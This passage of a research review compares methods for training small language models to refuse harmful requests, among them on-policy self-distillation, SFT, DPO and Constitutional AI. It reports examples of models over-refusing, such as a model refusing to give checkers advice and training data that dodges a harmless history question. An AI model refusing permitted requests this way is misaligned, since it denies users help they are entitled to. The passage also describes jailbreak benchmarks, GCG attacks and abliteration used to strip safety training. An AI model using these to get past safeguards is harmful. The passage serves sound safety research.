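The student writes the answer $y_S$ without the guideline, and the teacher writes $y_T$ with it. The term $\bar\ell_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer when it is not given the guideline. A high score means that the student assigns a high probability to its own answer and a low probability to the teacher's.

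Two invented requests show how the score works. The first asks plainly how to track a wife without her knowledge. The student refuses, and it assigns its own refusal an average log-probability of −0.4 per token. It assigns the teacher's similarly worded refusal an average of −0.6, so the score is −0.4 − (−0.6) = 0.2. The second request asks for a scene in a novel in which a husband hides a tracker, with enough detail to convince an expert. The student complies, and its answer averages −0.5. The teacher offers a scene that leaves out the method, and the student assigns this response an average of −2.3, a typical probability of about 10% per token. The score is −0.5 − (−2.3) = 1.8, so the second request is much more likely to enter the training set.

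However, the score measures a difference in wording, which is not always a difference in safety. If the disguise hides the harm from the teacher as well as the model, both answers comply, so the score is low and the filter discards an important training example. If the generator mistakenly produces a harmless request and the teacher refuses it, the score is high.

### What PolicyAlign found

Each cell in the table gives three percentages. The first is the average ASR over two sets of plain harmful requests (StrongREJECT and AdvBench) and two sets of jailbreaks (WildJailbreak and Fortress). The second is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answers in full, and the third is average accuracy on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

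| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.32 / 92.0 / 24.74 | 31.52 / 94.4 / 43.79 | 23.93 / 96.4 / 51.79 |
| Guideline in prompt | 8.16 / 68.8 / 25.14 | 19.29 / 85.2 / 44.86 | 7.46 / 82.4 / 50.25 |
| SFT | 5.62 / 73.2 / 21.25 | 8.03 / 81.6 / 38.04 | 3.65 / 80.0 / 46.73 |
| Reinforcement learning, guideline-based reward | 5.61 / 79.4 / 24.77 | 7.50 / 82.0 / 43.62 | 3.49 / 86.2 / 51.00 |
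| PolicyAlign | 4.73 / 90.0 / 24.82 | 6.95 / 88.8 / 44.58 | 2.99 / 90.4 / 52.07 |

All three kinds of training reduce harmful answers more than the prompt does, and their results are within about one percentage point of each other. The methods differ more in how much they lower other scores. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the XSTest score falls by 2 points with PolicyAlign, 19 with SFT and 23 with the prompt. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT also reduces accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 53.4% to 40.4%, while PolicyAlign leaves it at 54.2%. An additional test on Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. SFT gave an ASR of 7.28% and an XSTest score of 67.2%, while PolicyAlign gave an ASR of 5.61% and an XSTest score of 87.6%.

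On WildJailbreak, SFT is slightly safer than PolicyAlign for two of the three models in the table, with rates of 4.55% against 4.75% at 14 billion parameters and 9.50% against 11.18% at 3 billion. PolicyAlign's lower average at 14 billion comes mostly from StrongREJECT, where the SFT model gave harmful answers to about seven of 313 requests and the PolicyAlign model gave none. The evidence that PolicyAlign preserves helpfulness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes models safer than SFT does.

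The filter accounts for much of the result. When Wu and colleagues chose requests at random instead of filtering them, with the same training budget, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 12.4% to 25.9% on WildJailbreak and from 15.8% to 28.0% on Fortress. SFT scored 13.7% and 17.8%, so on-policy self-distillation without the filter did considerably worse than SFT. The paper does not specify whether SFT also used the filtered requests. Wu and colleagues also trained with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. PolicyAlign had a lower ASR than SFT on both benchmarks at every size, and going from 500 to 1,000 examples helped more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

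As in SGASA, the student outperforms the prompted model that it imitates. On WildJailbreak, the 7-billion-parameter model gives harmful answers to 33.3% of requests with the guideline in its prompt, but to 12.4% after training. It may help that the requests selected for training are mostly ones where the guideline changes the answer, and that the teacher gradually improves. The student also refuses fewer harmless requests than the prompted model, perhaps because the generator wrote only harmful requests, so the student had little chance to copy the teacher's excessive caution.

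Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B with three professional codes: the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, the American Bar Association's rules of conduct, and the CFA Institute's code for financial analysts. GPT-4o rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Field and test | Untrained | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedSafetyBench | 1.753 | 1.100 |
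| Law, GuardSet-X | 3.942 | 2.083 |
| Finance, GuardSet-X | 4.294 | 2.212 |
| Finance, TRIDENT | 1.926 | 1.132 |

In finance, the model trained with PolicyAlign still answered 99.3% of harmless requests, compared with 85.6% after SFT. Its accuracy on questions about company accounts stayed at 42%, while SFT reduced it to 35.3%. In medicine, accuracy on examination questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3% with PolicyAlign and to 46.0% with SFT. The method therefore works with guidelines other than a general list of dangers. However, the lawyers' code also covers reasonable fees and conflicts of interest, among other matters, and a single harmfulness score cannot show which of its rules the model has learned. The average scores above 2 on GuardSet-X also mean that many answers were still at least mildly harmful.

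### Separating the training method from the source of the answers

SFT differs from PolicyAlign both in training on fixed answers and in where those answers come from. The large model that wrote the requests also wrote the SFT answers, whereas a copy of the student writes PolicyAlign's corrections. SFT may therefore worsen mathematics and XSTest scores because the student has to imitate a different model's style, rather than because the answers are fixed.

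Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their method, OPSA, trains the student on its own answers, token by token. They compared it with ThinkSafe, which instructs a model to refuse harmful requests, filters out the answers that fail to be safe, and then uses SFT to train the model on its remaining answers. Both methods used the same collection of requests and updated all the weights. Across five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, OPSA gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. The gains were largest on the smaller models, at 8.85 points for 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 for 0.6 billion.

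Their explanation is that SFT weights every token of an answer equally, while the first few tokens determine whether the answer is a refusal. They measured the gap between a safety-prompted teacher and the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model on 500 harmful requests. The gap was largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was also especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". On-policy training automatically concentrates on these tokens, because tokens on which teacher and student already agree contribute little to the loss.

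A second team, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), reran both methods in *EOPSA* and compared SFT, reinforcement learning and self-distillation on three reasoning models. Their teachers receive only a short hint that labels each request as harmful and to be refused, or as harmless and to be answered in full. The experiment therefore compares training methods but does not test whether a model can learn to apply a guideline. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests answered safely, the percentage of harmless requests not answered in full, and average accuracy on reasoning tests.

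| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers (STAR-1) | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| SFT on the model's own answers (ThinkSafe) | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
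| Standard on-policy self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 / 60.5 | 94.2 / 4.0 / 73.9 | 75.6 / 5.4 / 66.1 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

On-policy training has a smaller advantage over SFT when the model writes its own answers for both. Standard on-policy self-distillation is 1 to 5 points safer than ThinkSafe, has about the same effect on reasoning, and refuses slightly more harmless requests. In PolicyAlign's comparison, SFT refused more harmless requests than on-policy training did. Much of the over-refusal that Wu and colleagues attribute to SFT could therefore come from the source of its answers, though ThinkSafe's training data also include harmless requests.

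All three models were at least as safe after reinforcement learning as after standard on-policy self-distillation, and the largest was much safer. However, reinforcement learning led to more refusals of harmless requests and slightly worse reasoning. Its safety scores may also be too high, because Llama Guard both supplied the reward during training and judged the test answers.

The ranking also changes with the attack. Liu and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen3-4B with GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply. The original model resisted 79 of 100 attempts, ThinkSafe 88 and EOPSA 83, but OPSA only 63 and STAR-1 only 55. The OPSA and STAR-1 models were therefore easier to break with GCG than the original, although both did far better than it on ordinary jailbreaks.

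### Which corrections help

EOPSA improves on standard self-distillation by ignoring most of the teacher's corrections. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the difference between teacher and student, and that 71% of those tokens are unrelated to safety. The hint also changes the teacher's punctuation and choice of verbs, and standard self-distillation trains the student to copy these changes too. The same problem could affect PolicyAlign's sensitivity score, which does not separate differences in style from differences in safety.

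EOPSA keeps a correction only if it marks a turn from compliance to caution, such as "but" in place of "then", or involves a word from a list related to risk or intention. It also limits the length of the student's answers, because a teacher that has to continue from a long harmful passage often fails to return to a refusal. The limit starts at 128 tokens and rises when the teacher can bring at least 75% of the answers back to a refusal. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the length limit alone raised safety from 83.5% to 86.1%, the token filter alone to 89.2%, and both together to 91.2%. The full method used about seven tokens per answer instead of 654.

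In a separate test, Liu and colleagues also let the teacher change during training, as PolicyAlign does. They replaced the teacher's weights with the student's every 100 updates, without the token filter or the length limit. Safety on the same model rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. A teacher that improves along with its student can therefore explain how a student surpasses the original prompted model. PolicyAlign shows no such loss of ability, perhaps because its teacher changes more gradually and its training stops after 50 updates.

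Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer from the untrained model into a safe one. They trained each of three models separately with three of these instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For all three models, the more effective the instruction was, the safer the model was after training. Three instructions would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so the result for any single model is weak evidence, but agreement across all three is more convincing. A developer could use this check to compare wordings of a guideline without training a model on each.

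Some models hardly respond to safety prompts. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, found that a safety prompt reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B only from 4.59% to 4.46%. To make a stronger teacher, they took the model's average activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and added the difference at one layer for every token. This teacher gave no harmful answers but also refused harmless requests. To limit the damage, SafeSteer applies corrections to only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, most of them related to refusal, and trains on 100 harmful requests.

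SafeSteer reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B with no loss of general ability, but only from 5.26% to 4.06% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B. A teacher that always refuses therefore does not guarantee that the student will always refuse. SafeSteer also has no written guideline, so it can strengthen refusal but cannot teach the model which requests a particular developer wants it to answer. None of its twelve benchmarks measures over-refusal, which is a serious omission because the teacher refuses everything.

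Results differ on which direction of KL works better. Li and colleagues found that reverse KL preserved ability better, with Qwen2.5-7B averaging 53.8% on mathematics and programming, compared with 49.5% for forward KL. Liu and colleagues found that forward KL gave better results on both safety and reasoning, and OPSA uses an equal mixture of the two. The teachers may explain part of the difference. In SafeSteer, the student has essentially one behaviour to copy from its teacher, so losing the alternatives does little harm, whereas EOPSA's teacher reasons before it answers.

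*Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback of reverse KL most clearly. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, using a teacher with a safety constitution in its context, as in PolicyAlign. The student's score on one safety test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but it won only 25% of helpfulness comparisons against the original model. The constitution had made the teacher's answers shorter and more cautious, and reverse KL narrowed the student's answers further. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and why animal welfare groups condemn them, while the trained model began with a refusal. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain raised the helpfulness figure to 45.9% but lost the gain on the safety test.

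PolicyAlign's benchmarks could miss this kind of damage because XSTest measures only compliance and the ability tests check only final answers. A model that answers everything correctly in two curt sentences would score well on both. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the teacher on a mixture of guideline-following answers and full, ordinary ones.

### Letting the model look up the guideline

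All the training methods so far aim to make the written guideline unnecessary when the model is used. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question that aim in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. In their method, ASCL, the model can search a document of 107 safety rules when a request seems risky and reason about whether the retrieved rules apply. SFT teaches the model to use the search tool, and reinforcement learning then rewards safe answers to harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones.

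The experiment compared ASCL with SFT on STAR-1, whose reasoning cites rules that the student model must remember. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered safely and the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.7 / 6.0 | 68.9 / 5.1 | 73.8 / 5.9 |
| One-sentence safety reminder in prompt | 77.9 / 12.5 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 88.7 / 14.4 |
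| Rule search, no training | 92.8 / 23.4 | 96.6 / 22.7 | 97.7 / 28.4 |
| SFT on STAR-1 with added harmless requests | 83.1 / 18.2 | 84.7 / 15.2 | 88.5 / 15.0 |
| Rule search after SFT | 96.0 / 16.3 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 97.6 / 17.0 |
| Rule search after SFT and reinforcement learning | 98.9 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

On the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, a single sentence in the prompt did about as well as SFT on nearly 2,000 carefully filtered examples. One of the STAR-1 model's errors suggests why remembered rules can mislead. When asked how to beat one's wife at checkers, the model linked the question to its harassment policy and refused. The ASCL model retrieved the rules, determined that they did not apply, and gave advice on the game.

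To test whether the search itself mattered, Wang and colleagues rewrote their training data so that the model appealed to "my safety guidelines" from memory, then repeated SFT and reinforcement learning. The resulting models did worse on general reasoning than those with the search tool. This is the most direct evidence here that training rules into the weights itself harms general reasoning. However, anyone who downloads the search-based model must also run the search tool, and the full ASCL models still scored 1 to 2.5 points lower on reasoning than models with the same tool but no ASCL training.

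The near-perfect final scores should also be discounted somewhat, because Qwen3Guard both supplied the safety and compliance rewards and scored the tests. Most of the fall in over-refusal during reinforcement learning came from one test set, OR-Bench-Hard, where refusals by the 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 47.2% to 6.0%. On the other four sets, refusals fell by 0.3 to 6 percentage points. The harmless-looking training requests came from a larger collection by the makers of OR-Bench-Hard.

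### Baselines chosen by the inventors

In each of these studies, the researchers compared a method they had invented with others. Using the same starting model and tests rules out many other explanations for a difference, but it does not ensure that every method had equally good settings. Liu and colleagues selected the best checkpoint of EOPSA for the final tests but ran STAR-1, ThinkSafe and OPSA with their published settings. Fu and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights when they reproduced ThinkSafe, and they got better results than those reported by its inventors, who had used a kind of training that takes less compute.

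PolicyAlign and SafeSteer both compare against NSPO, a reinforcement learning method that restricts updates to directions that should not affect general ability. In PolicyAlign's tests, NSPO reduced the average ASR of Qwen2.5-7B from 31.52% to 8.15%. In SafeSteer's tests, the figure rose from 4.59% to 4.68%. The two papers used different test sets and judges. SafeSteer's requests also left much less room for improvement, although SafeSteer's own method reduced the figure to 1.48%. Either paper alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how well NSPO works in general.

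Even the untrained models' scores vary between studies. Both teams tested Llama-3.2-3B on AdvBench and had it choose the most probable token at every step. Wu and colleagues recorded an ASR of 2.12% with Qwen3Guard as judge, while Li and colleagues recorded 0.19% with Llama Guard 4. That gap is larger than any difference in average ASR between PolicyAlign and SFT.

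## Experiments on model size and on who writes the answers

When Wu and colleagues compared PolicyAlign with SFT, they changed both the training method and the source of the answers. Other researchers have varied the source on purpose. Some have the small model do as much of the work as possible, as Constitutional AI did with a 52-billion-parameter model. Others train copies of one student model on answers from different teachers.

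### Constitutional AI at 8 billion parameters

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, which wrote all the safety data itself. After some ordinary instruction training, the model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, and Zhang used 10,000 of these exchanges for SFT. The resulting model then answered each question twice, and GPT-4o, a much stronger proprietary model, picked the less harmful answer according to a principle. Zhang finally trained the model with DPO on 5,000 such pairs.

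On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the ASR fell from 71% to 42%. That is a large improvement for so little data, though the model still gave harmful answers to about two requests in five. Helpfulness also fell, with the average score on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, dropping by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a drop from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

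The final model also tended to repeat itself. In one case, it finished its answer and then repeatedly wished the user a great day and offered further help. Zhang traces this to the revisions used for SFT, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. In Zhang's account, a 52-billion-parameter model can separate such noise from the content, but an 8-billion-parameter model cannot and learns to repeat whatever comes at the end of an answer. Zhang concludes that the ability to self-improve may appear only in larger models.

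The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it involved only one model of one size. Zhang did not retrain the model on cleaned revisions or train a larger model on the noisy ones. Other faults could also make a model run on after it has finished its answer, such as training text that does not clearly mark where an answer ends.

One of the published examples suggests a different weakness in the data. A user asks which bank robbers in history were the most successful, and the model begins a list with John Dillinger. According to the critique, the answer contains nothing offensive, but the question's admiring tone is a problem. The revision replaces the history with remarks on the seriousness of crime. In the DPO stage, GPT-4o compared two new answers for toxicity and bias and chose one that declined because the research would supposedly take too much work. This trains the model to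 evade a fairly harmless question. Zhang did not measure over-refusal, so it is unknown whether such examples made the model refuse too often.

*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a 2026 Stanford course project also by a Xue Zhang, followed up on the emoji explanation. Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove loops, emojis and broken-off sentences without changing whether an answer refused or complied. It did this once before SFT and again before GPT-4o compared the pairs, so that noise from the first stage could not return in the second. DPO then used 9,844 pairs, about twice as many as in the original run.

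The only evidence from this project is its training curves. The loss fell smoothly, and the share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 32% to 68%. These numbers describe how the model rates texts it is given, whereas repetition appears when it writes freely. Zhang notes that the curves resemble the healthy part of the curves from the original run, which ended in a model that repeated itself. The project includes code for measuring the ASR, MT-Bench scores and repetition, but reports no results from it. Cleaning the revisions is a sensible precaution, but nobody has yet shown that it stops the repetition or preserves the gain in safety.

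### Small models as their own critics

In Constitutional AI, if a critique misses the harm in an answer, that harm ends up in the training data. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined the critique step in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because all four normally refuse harmful requests, the researchers first suppressed the refusals with abliteration, a technique that removes a single direction from the model's activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The critique prompt served as a minimal guideline, asking whether the answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. The researchers did not train a model on the rewritten answers, so the results describe the quality of the answers as potential training data, not the behaviour of a model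 trained on them.

The quality differed by model family. Llama 3.1-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on the same Llama base removed much of the harm from their answers, and the reasoning model removed all of it in several categories. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved less, mostly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques contained suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added a warning and left the harmful content in place. SFT on such revisions would train a student model to warn the user and then comply.

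Abliteration may explain part of the gap between families. On a test that asks whether everyday actions are wrong, it reduced Qwen's accuracy from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama lost less than one point. But Gemma lost only two points and scored far higher than Llama (71.8% against 59.4%), yet was still a poor critic, so a good score on moral questions does not guarantee useful critiques. All four models still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so they could often recognise harm when given a list of options, even if they missed it in an open-ended critique.

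Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, used separate models to judge the small model's answers. Their method, Self-MOA, trains models of 1 to 2 billion parameters without human labels or a written guideline. Over 15 rounds, helper models expand a set of attack prompts by rephrasing the requests and hiding their intent. The target model writes several answers to each prompt, Llama-Guard-3-8B scores them for safety, and a 13-billion-parameter model scores them for helpfulness. A variant of DPO then trains the target model on pairs of its own answers, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness.

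Before applying Self-MOA, Saha and colleagues removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. This makes the effect of Self-MOA easier to see, but also means that the gains do not apply to an ordinary released model. On sets of harmful requests, a separate classifier rated the models trained with Self-MOA 41.2% safer than the stripped models. It also rated them 17.1% safer than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs, although Self-MOA used a sixth to an eleventh as much data.

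Human ratings give a less favourable picture. Annotators scored the safety of answers to 30 requests per model, with 5 as the best score.

| Model | Safety training removed | Self-MOA | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 2.10 | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 2.43 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.77 | 3.67 | 3.80 |

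Self-MOA improved every model, but it beat the human-labelled data on only two of the four. Saha and colleagues report an average lead of 7.9%, which comes entirely from Gemma 2. Without that model, the averages are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for the human labels. With only 30 requests and one annotator per answer, small differences mean little. The two datasets also differ in more than who labelled them, since other models wrote the answers in the human-labelled set.

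Small models can evidently write useful training answers for themselves. The evidence that they can also judge those answers is weaker. GPT-4o did part of the judging in Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, and larger evaluators did all of it in Self-MOA. SGASA comes closest to showing that small models can do the judging themselves, because its models labelled their own requests.

### Teachers for a student of 1.5 billion parameters

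In the EASE paper, Shi and colleagues tested whether the strongest available model is the best teacher for a small one before choosing a teacher for their own method. They gave several models the same 10,000 harmful requests with the matching policies, discarded harmful answers, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the remaining answers. The teachers were three ordinary Qwen models, with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and several reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output).

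The reasoning models were much better teachers than the ordinary ones, even when a prompt told the ordinary models to write out their thinking first. Among the reasoning models, the one with 14 billion parameters produced a safer student than the 32-billion version or R1 itself. The 7-billion version sometimes answered harmful requests, and its student did considerably worse even after a filter removed those answers. Shi and colleagues suggest that a very small student cannot follow the reasoning of a much stronger model, but that the teacher must still reason soundly.

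This ranking is based on only 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. At a safety rate of about 80%, the margin of error is around five percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two teachers could be due to chance. As in EASE's main results, Llama-Guard-3-8B both filtered the training answers and scored the test, which could favour a teacher whose harmful answers it fails to detect.

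Shi and colleagues also attribute EASE's advantage over their version of deliberative alignment to the smaller teacher. But that advantage is not consistent, even for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. With EASE, this student had a lower ASR on the full WildJailbreak test (6.9%, compared with 11.7% for deliberative alignment) but a higher ASR on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from online platforms (3.5%, compared with 2.2%).

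*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) directly contradicts the idea of an ideal teacher size. With a larger training set and other models, larger teachers wrote safer answers, but students' safety did not track their teachers' size or ability. Some students learned poorly even from teachers built on the same base model, and the gap between teacher and student persisted after reinforcement learning. STAR-1 is also hard to reconcile with a strict limit on teacher size, because the full DeepSeek-R1 effectively taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model. STAR-1's examples had passed a much stricter filter than those in EASE, so careful selection may matter more than the choice between two capable teachers.

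### Own answers against answers from other models

Other work suggests that the student should learn without a teacher. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety-related requests and varied only the answers. In one version, the model wrote several answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In others, the reward model chose from the answers of six or eleven models. In still others, an answer from GPT-4o or a larger open model was always the preferred one, and the student's own answer was always the rejected one. The table shows the ASR on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench.

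| Student | Own answers only | Pool of 6 models | Pool of 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o preferred to own | Larger open model preferred to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 10% | 39% | 25% | 22% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16% | 26% | 30% | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| Mistral v0.1, 7 billion | 1% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 30% | 33% |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 3% | 17% | 5% | 25% | 52% | 62% |
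| Qwen2, 7 billion | 27% | 45% | 30% | 35% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29% | 40% | 39% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| Mean | 14% | 28% | 22% | 26% | 54% | 55% |

Using a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for every model, and using a stronger model's answers as the preferred ones gave some of the highest. All the versions scored about the same on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

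Any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers can lower the DPO loss, which helps to explain the result. If GPT-4o writes all the preferred answers and the student writes all the rejected ones, the student can reduce the loss by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning when to refuse. The training data support this explanation. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, and the loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. When the student wrote both answers, the classifier was less accurate and the loss fell slowly.

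A more basic flaw in these pairs is also that nobody checked which answer was safer. Even if the student had refused a harmful request well, DPO would have made that refusal less probable because the student had written it.

Another comparison in the same experiment separates the effect of the preferred answers from that of the rejected ones. Training on the human-labelled pairs, which contain only other models' answers, led to a mean ASR of 26%. Wang and colleagues then kept the preferred answers but replaced the rejected ones with the student's own, and the mean ASR rose to 57%. The preferred answers came from other models in both cases, so the worse result must be due to using the student's own unchecked answers as the rejected ones.

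It is unclear which features of style the students exploited. For one model with an ASR of 51%, the rate was 49% after the two answers were matched for length, 60% after their format was cleaned up, and 53% after they were matched for relevance. The advantage of own answers over a mixed pool also depends on how harmful answers are counted. The table uses ratings by GPT-4o and counts only the most harmful grade. By a cruder count, which treats answers without standard refusal phrases as harmful, the pool of eleven models did as well as own answers for one student and better for the other five. Such counts miss many refusals, but the disagreement makes the smaller gaps in the table less certain than the large ones. The experiment used no written guideline and did not measure over-refusal.

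SpecAlign's pairs also mix answers from two models, but these problems should affect them less because the two answers in each pair are worded similarly and a judge has confirmed that the rejected one breaks a rule.

### What the student's own answers can and cannot preserve

SFT has no rejected answers, so the case for own answers has to rest on something else. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, the paper that introduced the method tested by Fu and by Liu and their colleagues, argue that own answers change the model least. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the untrained student's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $Z(x)$ be the probability that a safety filter accepts its answer. For any source $q$ whose answers all pass the filter,

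$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^{*})-\log Z(x)$$

where $q^{*}$ is the student's own distribution of answers after the filter has removed the unsafe ones. The last term is the same for every source. If the student answers a request safely one time in five, it equals −log 0.2, or about 1.6, and no training data can avoid that much change. The first term on the right is zero only if the training answers follow $q^{*}$. A teacher with a different style adds to it, even when its answers are just as safe.

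In practice, a student may almost never answer a harmful request safely, so ThinkSafe has to prompt it to refuse, which moves the data somewhat away from $q^{*}$. The argument is also only about how much the model changes, not how safe it becomes. A filter that accepts harmful answers has its own $q^{*}$, and training towards that $q^{*}$ would preserve the student's faults as well as its abilities.

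*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) provides some evidence that training on safety data from external teachers has drawbacks. It tested three such datasets on LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images and text. All three substantially reduced the ASR, but the trained models refused more harmless requests, and their weights and answers drifted away from the original model's. Liu and colleagues had found the same rise in over-refusal in text models when they compared STAR-1 with ThinkSafe.

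*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became easier to jailbreak after SFT on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, although only 3.1% of the attacks succeeded against o1-mini itself. One suggested cause is that students amplify small weaknesses in their teacher, and a teacher's data can also pass on other unwanted traits. A simpler possibility is that the fine-tuning erased some of the students' earlier safety training without replacing enough of it.

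Fine-tuning can have this effect even when the data are unrelated to safety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary questions and varied who answered them: the model itself, a mixture of four models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, or people. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a seriously harmful answer.

| Source of the ordinary answers | Plain requests | Requests with a jailbreak |
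|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| The model itself | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Four small models | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| People | 47.2% | 54.5% |

Here, training on the model's own answers damaged safety the most under jailbreaks, even though those answers were the most familiar to it. On average, text by other small models was about twice as hard for the model to predict as its own, and human text was about five times as hard. Yet human answers did the most damage only on plain requests, so unfamiliar text does not appear to be the main threat to safety. Training on answers close to the model's own style does not protect safety unless someone also selects those answers for safety.

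Mixing sources had no consistent effect. When small models wrote the answers, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was safer after training on a mixture than on a single source (39.6% of its answers under jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 64.1%). When the largest models wrote them, it was less safe after training on the mixture (50.8%, compared with 30.1%). Schaffelder and Gatt suspect that several large models give conflicting examples of what to refuse. However, each mixture also combined different styles and kinds of safety training, so the number of sources may not be the cause.

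### A small teacher that corrects instead of writing

A teacher that only corrects the student's own answers, as in on-policy distillation, may need different strengths from one that writes the answers. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an unusually weak teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, which learned safety during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Its developers rewrote risky web pages as safer text, refusals or moral lessons before training the model on them. The chat version of SafeLM scores only 26.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, so it does little better than guessing.

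The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same design with ordinary pretraining. All versions received the same conversation and safety training. The table shows average ASR on four sets of harmful requests, before and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, and average accuracy on four general tests.

| Version | ASR before → after mathematics training | General ability |
|---|---|---|
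| SafeLM | 0.2% → 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, no teacher | 2.6% → 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8% → 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, SafeLM as teacher, training on the teacher's text | 0.3% → 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, SafeLM as teacher, on-policy | 0.2% → 5.2% | 48.2% |

The student kept its general ability and acquired much of the teacher's safety. With an ordinary teacher, or with training on the teacher's own text, the student was no safer after the mathematics training than with no teacher. Before that training, all the versions looked almost equally safe, so a test like the one in EASE, which scores students only once, could not have shown the difference between these teachers. Shang and colleagues used reverse KL for on-policy training and forward KL for training on the teacher's own text, so the comparison between the two is not fully controlled.

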